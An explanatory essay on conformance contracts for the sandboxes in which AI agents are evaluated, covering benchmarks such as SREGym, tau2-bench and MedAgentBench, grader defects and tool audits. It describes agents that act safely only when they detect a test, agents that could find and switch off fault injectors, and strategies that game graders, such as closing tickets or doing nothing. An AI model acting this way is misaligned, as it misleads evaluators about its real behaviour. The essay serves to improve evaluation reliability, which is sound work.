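# Conformance contracts for the environments in which AI agents are tested

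## What a sandbox score is meant to show

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that runs it. It works over many steps, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call. Companies give such agents access to cloud accounts, server clusters and business software. Before doing so, they or someone they trust commonly test the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy or imitation of the system it will work in, and the test produces a score. A conformance contract is a checkable list of what the sandbox must do, what it must not do, and its acknowledged differences from the live system. It is meant to help people who did not build the sandbox understand what the score is based on.

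One example is the repair of a failing online service in *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that keep services running. The benchmark deploys a social-network application as a set of small cooperating programs on Kubernetes, the software that starts, places and restarts programs across a cluster of machines. The benchmark then puts a wrong network port into the configuration of the user service, so that users' requests fail. The agent gets tools to read performance metrics, search logs, trace requests between programs and run commands on the cluster. It first submits a written diagnosis, and later a notice that it has finished the repair.

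The environment is everything the agent observes or acts on during such a test: the tools, the data, the cluster and its network, and the simulated users. The grader is the code or model that decides whether the agent succeeded. SREGym has two graders. A language model compares the agent's diagnosis with the true cause using nine yes-or-no questions, and a program checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. The environment provider is whoever builds and runs the environment, and production is the live system where the agent will eventually work.

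Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators give the agent several attempts at each task, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls trials. The score is usually the share of trials that the grader passes. According to Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The second figure matters more to an operator who plans to have the agent handle every night's incidents.

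### Why not test in production

Agents are tested in sandboxes rather than in production partly because their mistakes in production can do real harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but can't undo a file deletion or a payment that an agent has already made. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, says its main current concern is accidental damage to infrastructure. Testing in production also raises problems of cost and privacy, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds that real systems are irreproducible. An outage does not happen the same way twice, for example, so two agents never face the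 same one.

Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on each of 90 problems, which meant 270 outages per agent, and then repeated the exercise with background disturbances switched on. No operator would break a working service that often to compare two agents.

### Kinds of environment

Evaluators can choose among roughly six kinds of environment, of which recorded logs reproduce the least of production's behaviour. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) takes a fault verified in a running system, saves the output available from the diagnostic tools at the time, and returns the saved output whenever an agent makes the corresponding query. Every agent therefore gets the same real evidence. But the replay covers only the queries in the snapshot, and the agent cannot repair anything because a recording does not respond to changes.

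A language model can also simulate the tools, as in the safety benchmark ToolEmu. This allows tests to cover more tools, because the model can imitate a tool from a description before anyone has written code for it. However, the imitation may contradict itself or invent a result. According to Li and colleagues' review of safety benchmarks, 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified were validated as real-world risks, so close to a third may be partly due to the imitation or the grading.

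To simulate tools in code, a programmer defines what each call does to a small database. Such an environment is fast, easy to reset and easy to inspect. But it includes only the behaviour the programmer took the time to write, which is often a plausible reply without the side effects the real call would have.

Emulators of cloud services accept the same requests as a commercial cloud but keep the resulting machines, storage and permissions as records on a local computer. An agent can use its ordinary command-line tools unchanged. The main weakness is coverage, because the maintainers have to track the services that the cloud company keeps adding, and they may omit permission checks, usage limits or delays.

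SREGym belongs to a fifth kind, which runs real software in containers, the sealed packages in which cloud programs normally run. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) also belongs to this kind. It runs a microservice application under continuous traffic while a seeded schedule injects the same sequence of faults for every agent. Real programs produce the error messages, but the traffic and faults are artificial, and an agent may be able to detect the machinery that generates them. Clark and colleagues report that in two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the fault injectors ran as identifiable programs inside the cluster, where an agent could find them and switch them off.

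The remaining option is to test on a live system, which doesn't have to imitate anything. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (2025) tested agents in the production environment of MontyCloud, a cloud-management company. The agents completed their tasks but strayed from expected policies and validation steps. Existing assessment methods missed these deviations because they appeared only at runtime. As already described, testing on a live system can cause harm, and the run cannot be repeated.

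### Five premises between score and production

Nobody wants to know how an agent behaves in a sandbox for its own sake. The score is evidence for a claim about production, and one can write down what the step from one to the other assumes. Li and colleagues' survey of environments supplies most of the notation. The environment has a state *s* that the agent cannot see directly. A function *P* gives the probability that an action turns one state into another, and a function *O* gives the probability of each observation that the agent might receive. The agent is a policy π, which picks the next action from the history of what the agent has done and seen. With a single pass-or-fail verdict *g* at the end of a trial, in place of the running rewards in the survey, a sandbox score estimates

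$$J_{\text{sandbox}} = \mathbb{E}_{\,s_0 \sim D,\ \pi,\ P,\ O}\,[\,g(\tau)\,]$$

where *D* is the mix of tasks and starting conditions that the evaluator chose and τ is the full record of a trial, states included. What matters for use is the same quantity with production's own mix *D\**, its own *P\** and *O\**, and true success *g\** in place of the grader's verdict. To treat the first number as a guide to the second is to accept five premises.

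1. The environment does what its interface promises, so that *P* and *O* are the functions the evaluator takes them to be. Where a contract records those promises, agreement with it is conformance.
2. The environment's responses match those of production in the same state: *P* and *O* agree with *P\** and *O\**. This agreement is fidelity.
3. The tasks and conditions in *D* predict results under *D\**. The degree to which they do so, for a stated use, is representativeness.
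4. The agent acts as it would in production. Whether it does may depend on distinguishability, which is how well it can tell the two apart.
5. The grader reads what really happened: *g* agrees with *g\**.

In practice these fail in clusters, but each can fail alone. Take the wrong-port repair again, with invented details.

Suppose the interface guarantees a clean reset between trials, but the reset misses one configuration file, which holds the port. The agent finds the right port by luck in its first trial, after forty minutes. In each of the next nineteen, it finds a healthy service and submits. Its score is 100%, and every response it received was one that production would have given in that state, but the evaluator has seen only one repair. Individual tools can also violate their documentation. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined a tool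 in the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench that adds data to a phone line. Its documentation requires an active line, but the code that enforces this had been commented out. When the researchers called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes, drafted a bill for $80 and reported success. None of the benchmark's reference solutions reaches that defect, so its effect on published scores may be small.

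Suppose instead that the reset works and the sandbox applies configuration changes at once, as its documentation states. In production the same change takes four minutes, during which a query still returns the old port. The agent never had to wait in the sandbox, so it didn't learn to. In production it corrects the port, reads the old value, decides that the repair has failed and undoes it. This is a failure of fidelity alone, and evaluators are poorly placed to catch it. According to Li and colleagues' survey, methods for checking whether an environment is correct are well established, but the evaluation of fidelity is under-researched.

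Perfect responses do not help if the tasks are the wrong ones. Suppose each of fifty trials has one fault in an otherwise silent cluster, and an agent fixes all fifty by pursuing the first anomaly it sees. That strategy could fail in a production cluster with a dozen harmless anomalies at any hour. Clark and colleagues tested a similar case by adding two random disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes and unrelated to the real fault. The rate of correct diagnosis fell for every pairing of agent and model they tried. For Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. They found that the agents consistently mistook the first plausible anomaly for the target failure. Repair rates generally held up better than diagnosis rates, so how much a quiet sandbox overstates an agent's ability depends on which rate is used.

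The fourth premise is that the agent behaves the same way in the sandbox as in deployment. Suppose an evaluator tests whether an agent asks for approval before it deletes stored data, and it asks in every trial. But the test cluster is twenty minutes old and has "eval" in its name, and in a cluster with three years of history the same agent deletes the data before asking. Li and colleagues' review of safety benchmarks lists deceptive alignment as the worry here, meaning that an agent behaves safely during evaluation while it pursues other aims in deployment. The inference fails just as badly without deceit. An agent's actions depend on what it has observed, and an agent trained in many sandboxes could simply have learned different habits for environments that look like sandboxes.

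Finally, the grader may check the wrong thing. If it checks only whether the incident ticket reads "resolved", an agent can pass by closing the ticket while the port is still wrong. Anthropic illustrates the distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight when the real outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that only restarts programs can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, because restarting clears the alert without fixing the defect. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a more extreme case in MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's electronic records. Its tool returns a success message for each change to a record, but no code makes the change, and the grader accepts the message as evidence. The success rate on those tasks therefore measures only whether the agent sent the right request.

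### Provider, evaluator and deployer

A team that builds the sandbox, runs the test and operates the service can settle many doubts about these premises by asking a colleague. Often, though, three parties each hold part of the knowledge. The provider, who builds the sandbox, knows what it simplified. The evaluator, who runs the test and publishes the score, knows the tasks and the grader. The deployer, who puts the agent to work, knows the production environment and the intended use, but may see only the score.

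The split between provider and evaluator is already common. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents that operate a desktop computer, runs its sandboxes on the hosting company Modal and adapts its environment software from another research group's. UK AISI publishes plug-ins called sandbox providers and has helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research adopt them. OpenJarvis' *environment* module has a class named EnvironmentProvider, which starts, resets and shuts down the external system that a benchmark needs and validates its state.

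Once the parties are separate, a failed trial becomes hard to interpret. El Filali and Bedar (2026) observe in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a failure may reflect an ambiguous task or a broken test rig and have nothing to do with the agent's ability. For example, if a command times out after thirty seconds, the agent's program may have been too slow, or the provider's machine may have stopped responding. UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, the documentation for those plug-ins, now defines a field for the provider to report which of the two it believes happened, so that a grader can keep the provider's failures out of the agent's score. Before that, graders that counted a program's overrun as a wrong answer counted every timeout as one, including those caused by the provider.

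Disclosure can also fail to reach the people who need it. The MedAgentBench paper discloses that changes to records do not take effect, but the agent's instructions and tool descriptions do not mention this. A hospital that looks only at the success rate would not learn of it either.

A contract would put such knowledge where all three parties can use it. Each clause is one checkable statement, for instance that a reset restores every configuration file. The evaluator can check it with a probe, which is a test call made to verify a clause. If configuration changes take effect faster than in production, the contract lists this as a declared difference, and the deployer can judge whether it matters for the intended use. A containment clause would guarantee that nothing the agent does in the environment has effects outside it. The parties would have to repeat their checks because of drift, which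 is any change in production or the environment since the two were last compared.

"Conformance contract" is not yet a settled term, and it is easily confused with other uses of "contract". UK AISI uses the word for the methods that an agent's tools rely on to run commands and handle files. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, counts reset behaviour as part of an "environment contract", and *Apodex Discovery* (2026) calls the full specification of a task, its tools and its budgets a "static contract". The "interaction contract" in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) governs how agent and environment exchange messages. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a "behavior contract" binds the agent itself, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) proposes that the specification of a test environment serve as a readable contract between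 regulator, provider and technical expert. Bellibatlu and colleagues come closest to a conformance contract. They write one contract per tool and run a conformance checker against the code. However, they draw the clauses from the interface the tool advertises, so a tool could pass every clause and still behave differently from its counterpart in production.

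## What a conformance contract contains

A conformance contract consists of a stated use, a set of clauses, a list of declared differences and a version record. The stated use specifies which calls and starting conditions the contract covers. The version record identifies the two systems compared and the date the comparison expires.

This can be put exactly in the notation introduced earlier. Let *U* be the set of covered pairs (*s*, *a*) of a state and a call that the agent might make in it. Each clause *c* has a trigger *W<sub>c</sub>*, which picks out the situations where the clause applies, and a requirement φ<sub>c</sub> on the next state *s′* and the observation *o* that comes back. The environment conforms when

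$$\forall c,\ \forall (s,a)\in U:\quad W_c(s,a)\ \Rightarrow\ \varphi_c(s,a,s',o)$$

for every *s′* and *o* that the environment can produce from (*s*, *a*).

The formula works for a clause about a single call. Clauses about resets, simultaneous calls or usage limits must refer to a longer stretch of the record, and a clause about delays may have to constrain a distribution, for instance by requiring that 95% of calls return within two seconds. The formula does not cover declared differences, because they are claims about production and nobody can verify them by examining the sandbox alone. It also does not cover containment, which concerns effects on other systems that the environment's own state does not record.

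The idea comes from design by contract, which the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s for program code. According to *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Meyer held that reliable software needs explicit preconditions, postconditions and invariants, with deterministic assertions to check them. A precondition must hold before a call, a postcondition after it, and an invariant throughout. Meyer made the caller responsible for meeting the precondition. If the caller breaks it, the bug is in the caller, and the routine need not produce a correct result. This rule does not suit a test environment, because the caller is the agent and the evaluator wants to see its mistakes. A conformance contract therefore has to specify what happens when the agent breaks each precondition.

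### Deleting a storage bucket

A storage bucket is a named container for files in a cloud account. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent that removes unused buckets from a company's test accounts. The service and numbers in this example are invented, but Amazon's S3 storage service enforces the central rule that nobody can delete a bucket that still holds files. A provider writing a real contract would take each rule from the service's official documentation and confirm it with calls to the live service.

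The replies use standard HTTP status codes. A 204 means success with nothing to return, a 403 forbidden, a 404 not found, a 409 a conflict with the current state, and a 429 too many requests.

| Clause type | What it fixes | The clause for deleting a bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Interface and schema | The form of calls and replies | The call takes one bucket name. The reply is 204 with no body, or an error with a status and a code. |
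| Precondition | What must hold for the call to succeed | The caller has permission to delete the bucket, the bucket exists, and it holds no files, including old versions of files. |
| Effect | What a successful call changes | After a 204 the bucket is gone, and any later attempt to read from it returns 404. |
| Frame | What a call must leave unchanged | Apart from the log, a successful call alters only the named bucket. A refused call does not alter that either. |
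| Errors | The reply when a precondition fails | The service checks in this order: no permission, 403; no such bucket, 404; files present, 409. |
| Reset | The state at the start of each trial | Every bucket, file, old version, permission and setting matches the starting snapshot, whatever the last trial did. |
| Timing and concurrency | Delays, and the outcome of simultaneous calls | The bucket leaves all listings within one second. If one caller adds a file while another deletes the bucket, at most one of them succeeds. |
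| Resource limits | Quotas and how the service enforces them | The account accepts ten deletions a second and refuses any more with 429. |
| Logging | The record that graders and checkers read | Each call adds an entry with the time, caller, bucket and reply to a log that the agent cannot alter. |
| Containment | Effects outside the environment | No call reaches a live account, and the agent's credentials work nowhere else. |
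| Declared differences | Known departures from production | In production a deleted bucket can stay in listings for a minute. Sandbox buckets hold at most 1,000 files, while production buckets can hold millions. |
| Version and expiry | Which systems someone compared, and for how long that counts | The provider compared sandbox release 4.2 with the live service on 1 September 2026. The contract lapses after 90 days, or as soon as either system changes. |

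The frame clause is easy to forget because it covers what an operation must leave unchanged. A mock that deleted every bucket in the account in response to a request to delete one would still satisfy the effect clause, because the named bucket would be gone.

The order of the error checks can also change a result. Suppose the agent lacks permission and the bucket contains files. A mock that checks permission first returns a 403, which should lead the agent to ask for access, while one that checks the contents first returns a 409, which should lead it to look at the files.

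The limit of 1,000 files matters mainly to the deployer. Emptying a bucket that size takes a few calls, but emptying one with millions of files may take hours and hit the quota. A company with large buckets would learn from this entry that the score has little bearing on its case.

Now consider a mock that a programmer might write in a few minutes:

```python
buckets = {"old-logs": ["jan.csv", "feb.csv"]}

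def delete_bucket(name):
    if name not in buckets:
        return 404, {"code": "NoSuchBucket"}
    del buckets[name]
    return 204, None
```

A schema checker accepts this function because the call takes one name and each reply has a permitted status and the right fields. The checker doesn't detect that the function never returns 409, because a schema only lists the replies a service may give and doesn't require it to give any of them.

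A probe for the precondition puts a file in a bucket, tries to delete the bucket, and passes only if the call returns a 409 and the file is still there. Checking for the file is necessary because a mock could return the right error and delete the bucket anyway. The function above fails both checks because it returns 204 and deletes the bucket and its files.

For an agent with the task of deleting `old-logs`, the defect distorts the score in two ways. An agent that never looks inside the bucket passes in one call, so the score overstates its ability. The score also provides no evidence about the agent's caution, because the mock accepts a call that the production service would refuse. After that refusal, the agent would have to choose between stopping, asking someone, and emptying the bucket itself, which could destroy data somebody needs.

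### What existing interfaces specify

Several projects have published common interfaces for agent environments. These interfaces specify, in large part, how other software starts, drives and stops an environment. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* is a framework for isolated environments in which agents learn from rewards for what they do (reinforcement learning). Its main calls are `step()`, `reset()` and `state()`. According to Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together*, which announced the project, any environment that conforms to the specification automatically works with the company's online hub, and developers can then operate it by hand, set a model to work on its tasks, and inspect its tools. This kind of conformance is valuable to developers who would otherwise connect many benchmarks by hand, but it covers only the connection, so someone could wrap the faulty bucket mock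 in the same three calls and it would still conform.

The session interface of *AlphaDiana* has operations to execute a command, upload and download files, reset, close, and report metadata about the sandbox. The software that runs the tests can use any backend that implements these operations, but two such backends may give different scores. The paper includes a minimal backend as a teaching example, not for evaluating agents. It implements the interface, but it runs each command in the host machine's shell without isolation and reports that every command took 0.0 seconds, regardless of the actual time.

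These projects' requirements for reset go furthest beyond the form of the calls, and they differ in strength. *AlphaDiana* requires a reset because leftover files or packages can make a result depend on the order of the tasks, but its interface does not specify what must be true afterwards. A backend may restore a snapshot of the file system, clear temporary directories, restart services or recreate the state of the task. These methods give different guarantees. For example, clearing temporary directories leaves an installed package in place.

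Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, propose a standard for wrapping a benchmark once so that any evaluation platform can run it. Their compliance tests verify that resets are idempotent, meaning that a second reset changes nothing further. If *r* is the reset and *s*₀ the intended starting state, idempotence and the condition an evaluator needs are

$$r(r(s)) = r(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(s) = s_0 \ \text{ for every } s.$$

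The first does not imply the second. A reset that does nothing at all is idempotent.

*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026), a benchmark for agents that handle construction companies' finances, uses a stricter contract. It imitates 35 business applications, each of which implements the same six operations: seed, serve, snapshot, reset, compare two states, and list guarded calls. Restoring a snapshot must reproduce the saved state exactly. Seeding an application twice with the same inputs must produce snapshots that match byte for byte, which automated tests check. To make the snapshots match, Srivastava sets the clock by hand, fixes the random numbers, and derives record identifiers from the data instead of the time of creation.

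Even this guarantee covers only what the snapshot records. In the earlier example, the sandbox's reset missed one configuration file. If the snapshot missed that file too, the two snapshots would match, but the agent would still find the repaired port.

For environments built from running software, restoring the exact state in the middle of a trial may require too many resources. The interface in *EnvHarness* (2026) lets environments that live entirely in memory save their full state. Containers, browsers and game engines save only the arguments of their last reset, so restoring them is valid only at the boundaries between episodes. A contract for a Kubernetes sandbox could state the same limit, so that evaluators would know in advance that they could not rewind an agent to the middle of an outage.

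Lacoste and colleagues' tests also run several tasks at once, verify that the tasks stay isolated, and check that the benchmark stays within its declared resource bounds. A public registry would list each benchmark's version, hardware needs and compliance badges. As of March 2026, the standard was a proposal with nine wrapped benchmarks.

Each package must also include a scripted agent that is guaranteed to solve a few sample tasks, so that anyone can confirm that a correct solution earns the full reward. For the bucket task, the script would empty the bucket and then delete it, and it would earn full marks even in the faulty mock. Showing that the environment rejects incorrect actions requires a script that attempts them.

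Checking effects and frame clauses requires access to the state itself, which the agent does not have. Srivastava provides this access through the operation that compares two states. The grader uses it to look for changes the agent should have made and changes it was forbidden to make. A provider could use the same operation to test the tools, by calling each one with known inputs and confirming that nothing in the state changed beyond the tool's specified effects.

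Srivastava also describes something close to a containment clause. When an agent calls a tool that would send money, sign a document or file a form, the tool checks the arguments, records the call as unexecuted, and returns a message that a human must approve it. An agent that tries to go ahead fails the task, even if the payment is correct. Of the 1,014 task specifications, 278 include a step of this kind. A real bank portal might make the transfer without asking for approval, so a conformance contract would have to declare the safeguard as a departure from production.

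The benchmark has a register of intended discrepancies. Construction companies keep the same costs in several systems that do not quite agree, and the simulated company has mismatches of this kind on purpose. Each one has an entry in the register tied to the tasks that need it, and Srivastava treats any unregistered mismatch as a bug. A list of declared differences needs this rule, because otherwise a provider could explain away any defect after someone found it. But the register covers only mismatches between simulated applications, not those between a simulated application and the commercial product it imitates. The design reserves about a quarter of the tasks for copies of real systems, which would make it easier to compare the simulation with the commercial products, but so far only the fully simulated applications exist.

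### Contracts of other kinds

The behavior contracts in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* govern the agent, while conformance contracts govern its environment, and the two depend on each other. One rule in that method forbids an agent to treat a failed lookup as if it had found nothing. To test this rule, an evaluator needs an environment in which lookups sometimes fail, and the conformance contract's error clauses determine whether they do. If listing a bucket's contents always works in a sandbox, the evaluator will never catch an agent that reads a failed listing as "empty".

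A conformance contract could use two drafting habits from the same method. The first is to give each rule a permanent identifier, which it keeps even after it is retired, so old tests and records still refer to the right rule. The second is to put limits that change often, such as those on cost and delay, in a separate document with its own version. A published score could then cite the exact clauses it relied on, even if the provider later rewrote much of the contract.

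Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, use a "fairness contract" to compare harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and turns it into an agent. The contract sets fixed rules for some conditions, such as network access, and keeps others, such as the model and the budget, the same for every harness in a comparison. Each harness keeps its own prompts and recovery methods, which the evaluators record. These terms make the comparison fair, but they don't make the environment realistic, so two harnesses compared fairly in the faulty bucket mock could both get the same undeserved credit. Zhang and colleagues also inspect the requests actually sent to the model's provider, because a configuration file records only what the evaluator intended. Conformance contracts can use the same check.

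A service-level agreement is a commercial promise about how well a live service runs, such as 99.9% availability each month, often with compensation if the company misses the target. It doesn't specify what any particular call does, but its figures can help in drafting a conformance contract. For example, a service that only just meets 99.9% availability is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, so the provider of a sandbox that never goes down can state the difference in numbers.

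Consumer-driven contracts are the closest equivalent in ordinary software practice. When one online service (the consumer) depends on another, the consumer's developers write down the requests it sends and the parts of the replies it relies on. The other service's developers run these expectations as tests before each release. Such contracts can stay short because they cover only what a known consumer uses, and the consumer's developers can tell from its code which requests it will send. An agent's developers cannot predict its calls this way, because the agent chooses them while it runs.

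### Would a complete contract be as large as production?

The bucket example needed a dozen entries for a single call, and a cloud storage service has dozens of calls and settings, many of which interact. One might object that a complete contract would be as large as the production system. Official documentation also leaves some behaviour out. According to Hyrum's law, a software engineering adage, once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on everything it does, documented or not. On this view, the only full description of a large service is its code, and anyone who had the code could run it instead of writing a contract.

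The objection rests partly on confusing the number of states with the number of clauses. Ten independent on-off settings give a bucket 1,024 configurations, but a single clause stating that a bucket containing files cannot be deleted covers all of them. A contract can also deliberately leave details open. The table above requires an error code but does not specify the wording of any message, so a mock may use any wording. The list of clauses therefore grows with the number of rules. For a whole storage service, the list is still long, and nobody has shown that a provider could write it at reasonable cost.

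A contract needs to cover only a stated use. An agent that clears out test accounts does not need clauses about hosting websites or copying data between continents. Srivastava limited the simulated environment by scanning all 1,014 task specifications for the systems they mention, and dropped one accounting application from an earlier plan because none of the compiled tasks used it. Most of the applications fell into nine types, such as banking or payroll, with shared features, so Srivastava could build each type once and adapt it to each vendor. Clauses could also be written once for each type and adapted to each vendor.

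But a list of tasks doesn't reliably predict what an agent will try. An agent that finds a full bucket might set a rule that expires every file overnight, or close the whole account. If the contract covers only listing, emptying and deleting, it doesn't specify how the mock should respond to either action. The mock could then return a plausible but made-up reply that affects the score without anyone noticing. No reference solution reached the tau2-bench defect described earlier, but an exploring agent could have.

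A default clause can limit the damage from calls outside the stated use by requiring the environment to return an explicit "not supported" error and mark the trial. The error does hint to the agent that it is in a test, but the evaluator can then bound the effect of the marked trials on the pass rate. Suppose the agent passes 41 of 50 trials, fails 6, and leaves the covered range in 3. With full coverage it would have passed between 41 and 44, a rate of 82% to 88%. Discarding the three trials and reporting 41 out of 47 would be a mistake, because an agent may leave the covered range when it is being unusually inventive or reckless, and either would matter to the deployer.

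If the agent had left the range in 20 of the 50 trials, the bounds would be 40 percentage points apart and the score would be of little use. To narrow the gap, the provider could extend the contract to more calls, or the deployer could restrict the agent in production to the calls that the contract covers.

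## Checking an environment against its contract

To check whether an environment meets its contract, someone has to call the tools and look at what changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for tools in four benchmarks and reported their findings to three of the benchmarks' teams in September 2026. Their audit shows how the procedure works and how much it can miss.

### From a sentence to a verdict

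The phone-line tool in tau2-bench, which adds data to suspended lines, went through these steps:

1. The auditor reads what the tool advertises. The documentation says "Line status must be Active" and adds that the call raises an error if a check fails.
2. The auditor turns each sentence into a clause that a program can evaluate. Here the line in the call must have the status "Active" beforehand, and a call that breaks this rule must raise an error and change nothing. Each clause cites the file and line it came from, and a validator confirms that the quoted words are there.
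3. A program generates probes from the data in the sandbox. For each precondition it looks for one call that satisfies it and one that breaks it. It also prepares calls that differ in a single argument, to find out whether that argument does anything. For this clause it picked a customer's suspended line and a request for 40 gigabytes.
4. The program builds a fresh environment and takes a snapshot of its state.
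5. It calls the tool.
6. It takes another snapshot and compares the two. Here the comparison showed the added data and the draft bill.
7. It gives a verdict of "conforms", "violates" or "untestable". This clause got "violates", and the program stored the call, the changes and the tool's reply as evidence.

A clause is "untestable" if the program could not grade it, usually because no probe put the environment into the state that the clause describes. In tau2-bench, 96 of 180 clause results were untestable. A tool with untestable clauses still counts as conforming if the program could grade at least one of its clauses and none failed, so a deployer should ask for the results clause by clause.

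Ordinary test reports have the same weakness. The *Validation status* page for Fabric Harness, a software kit for building and running agents, lists a test job that finished normally although it had skipped all 17 tests that needed login credentials. The page marks that feature "unconfigured" instead of passed, and it has a separate status, "not established", for claims that go beyond the available evidence.

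Most of the judgement goes into turning sentences into clauses. To test whether this step is stable, Bellibatlu and colleagues had two sets of language-model sessions write contracts for the same tools, then ran both sets of contracts on the same probes. The verdicts agreed in 98 of 99 comparisons, excluding one tool for which a session had already read a worked example. But the same family of models wrote both sets, so the result is weak evidence of whether two people would agree.

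### What the audit found

The main audit covered 34 tools: 19 from tau2-bench, 7 from AgentDojo, 5 from MM-ToolSandbox and 3 from MedAgentBench. AgentDojo tests whether agents can work safely when the data they read contains hidden instructions, and MM-ToolSandbox tests agents that handle images as well as text. The researchers sorted defects into six classes, each with a rule that a program can apply.

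| Defect class | The rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success, but the advertised change is absent. | MedAgentBench reports that it has carried out an order, and no record changes. |
| Unenforced precondition | A precondition is false, but the tool gives no error or changes the state anyway. | tau2-bench adds data to a suspended line. |
| Ignored argument | Calls with different values for an argument all leave the same state. | AgentDojo's car rental drops the end time from the booking but repeats it in the confirmation. |
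| Partial effect | A call produces some of its advertised effects but not all. | AgentDojo marks a calendar event as cancelled, but the event still appears in the calendar. |
| Invariant break | A rule about the whole environment is false after a permitted series of calls. | None found. The researchers tested this rule only on faults they inserted. |
| Reset leak | The snapshot after a reset differs from the starting snapshot. | None found, and the audit produced no usable data on resets. |

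Across the 34 tools, the researchers confirmed seven tool defects and one flaw in a grader. They had chosen tau2-bench and MedAgentBench because they already knew of defects there, so these totals do not show how common such defects are.

For AgentDojo, they also wrote a contract for every tool that changes the environment's state. At least 5 of the 25 tools diverged from their advertised behavior. Besides the car rental and calendar event tools, these include a tool that invites people to a Slack workspace but never uses the email address it should send the invitation to. Two others ignore any new value that the programming language treats as false. For example, an agent that tries to stop a payment from recurring is told that the payment has been updated, but the payment still recurs.

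Of the remaining 20 tools, 17 conformed and 3 could not be tested because the checker crashed. One of those three is supposed to email new participants in a meeting, but the researchers could see from its code that it cannot send email. This is one reason to read the 5 as a minimum.

The checker made only one discovery, the calendar event, which it found among eleven AgentDojo tools that nobody had examined before. In the main audit, people found seven of the eight problems by reading the code, and an automatic scan for suspicious patterns found the other. Running the tools then confirmed the findings in every benchmark the researchers had connected to the checker, which did not include MedAgentBench.

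### When a simplification is a defect

Every sandbox leaves something out, so an auditor needs a rule for deciding which omissions are defects. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider a simplification benign if and only if it is advertised, meaning that the agent can read about it, for instance in the tool's documentation, the prompt or the tool's replies. They chose this standard because a benchmark measures the agent's behaviour, and the agent can act only on what it is told.

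Two airline tools in tau2-bench show how the rule works. Cancelling a reservation does not free the seats. The code logs "Seats release not implemented!!!", but no agent sees that message, so it does not excuse the omission. The researchers kept this as a finding but ranked it lower because the expectation that seats should be released also came from the maintainers' notes. The other tool changes the flights on a reservation without updating the flight database. A code comment documents this too, but the agent is never told that the database will be updated, so there is no violation.

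The rule makes the verdict depend less on the auditor's taste. It also lets a provider fix a violation by changing the text. If the tau2-bench maintainers deleted the sentence about active lines, the tool would conform, but a real phone company might still refuse to add data to a suspended line. Finding that out requires comparing the tool with the real service, which is a test of fidelity.

The rule also sets a different standard from a contract's list of declared differences, which is for the deployer, who may never see the tool's documentation. The disclosure in MedAgentBench's paper is a declared difference of sorts, but the agent does not see it. Telling the agent would satisfy the rule but also reveal that the hospital is not real, so in a case like this it may be better to implement the change.

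### Graders that trust the tool's report

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks, half of them questions about patients' records and half requests for an action, such as ordering a drug. When the agent sends an order, the benchmark software checks only that the request is readable before it reports success. It does not pass the order on to the record server because, according to the developers quoted in *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), the server takes around 90 seconds to start. Restarting it for each of the 150 action tasks would take nearly four hours if they ran one at a time.

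According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the grader judges 60 of the action tasks from the transcript alone. For the other 90, it also checks the live records, but it still judges the order itself from the transcript rather than reading it back from the records.

The developers published success rates on the action tasks for twelve models, ranging from 0% to 71.33%. These rates are still useful as a measure of requests sent, and *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses the benchmark this way, with judges that evaluate proposed orders instead of completed ones. But the design can penalise a careful agent, which may do worse than a careless one. An agent that checks the record after ordering a drug will find no order there and may order the drug again. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* reports that an agent can score up to 41.7% by finishing without acting, which makes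 inaction the best strategy for an agent trained on the benchmark.

*PhysicianBench* (2026) shows that a simulated hospital can save the changes an agent makes. Each task gets its own record server in an isolated container, and the agent's requests create orders that a grader could read.

A grader can also rely too much on values from the run, even when every tool works. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) builds long tasks for agents that work across several desktop applications, with a program to check each result. Of the 135 final checks it initially accepted, 76 referred only to values computed during the run. Such a check might accept a run in which the totals in a report and a spreadsheet match but are both wrong. The framework therefore ties its checks to known correct values.

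Running a correct solution through the grader, as Lacoste and colleagues require for their standard, would not catch this kind of error. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) tested the graders of simulated robot tasks on states that scripted experts never reach. A language model proposed the states, the simulator reproduced them, and the unmodified grader evaluated each one. This uncovered 61 defects in 49 of the 142 tasks. In 40 of the defects the grader accepted a failure, which can raise a score, and in 21 it rejected a success, which can lower one.

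### From a defect to a changed score

A defective tool does not necessarily change an agent's score. Bellibatlu and colleagues call a task *exposed* if its grader reads data that the defect can affect. A run *reaches* the defect if the agent makes the faulty call under the conditions that trigger it. The *verdict changes* if the grader would have given a different result with a correct tool.

Of tau2-bench's 2,285 phone-company tasks, 1,135 were exposed to the suspended-line defect. No reference solution, or gold path, reaches that defect or the missing seat release. The researchers replayed five gold paths for each of the two tools. The rest would not have reached the defects either, because every phone task makes the same call on an active line and the other airline tasks cancel nothing booked during the run.

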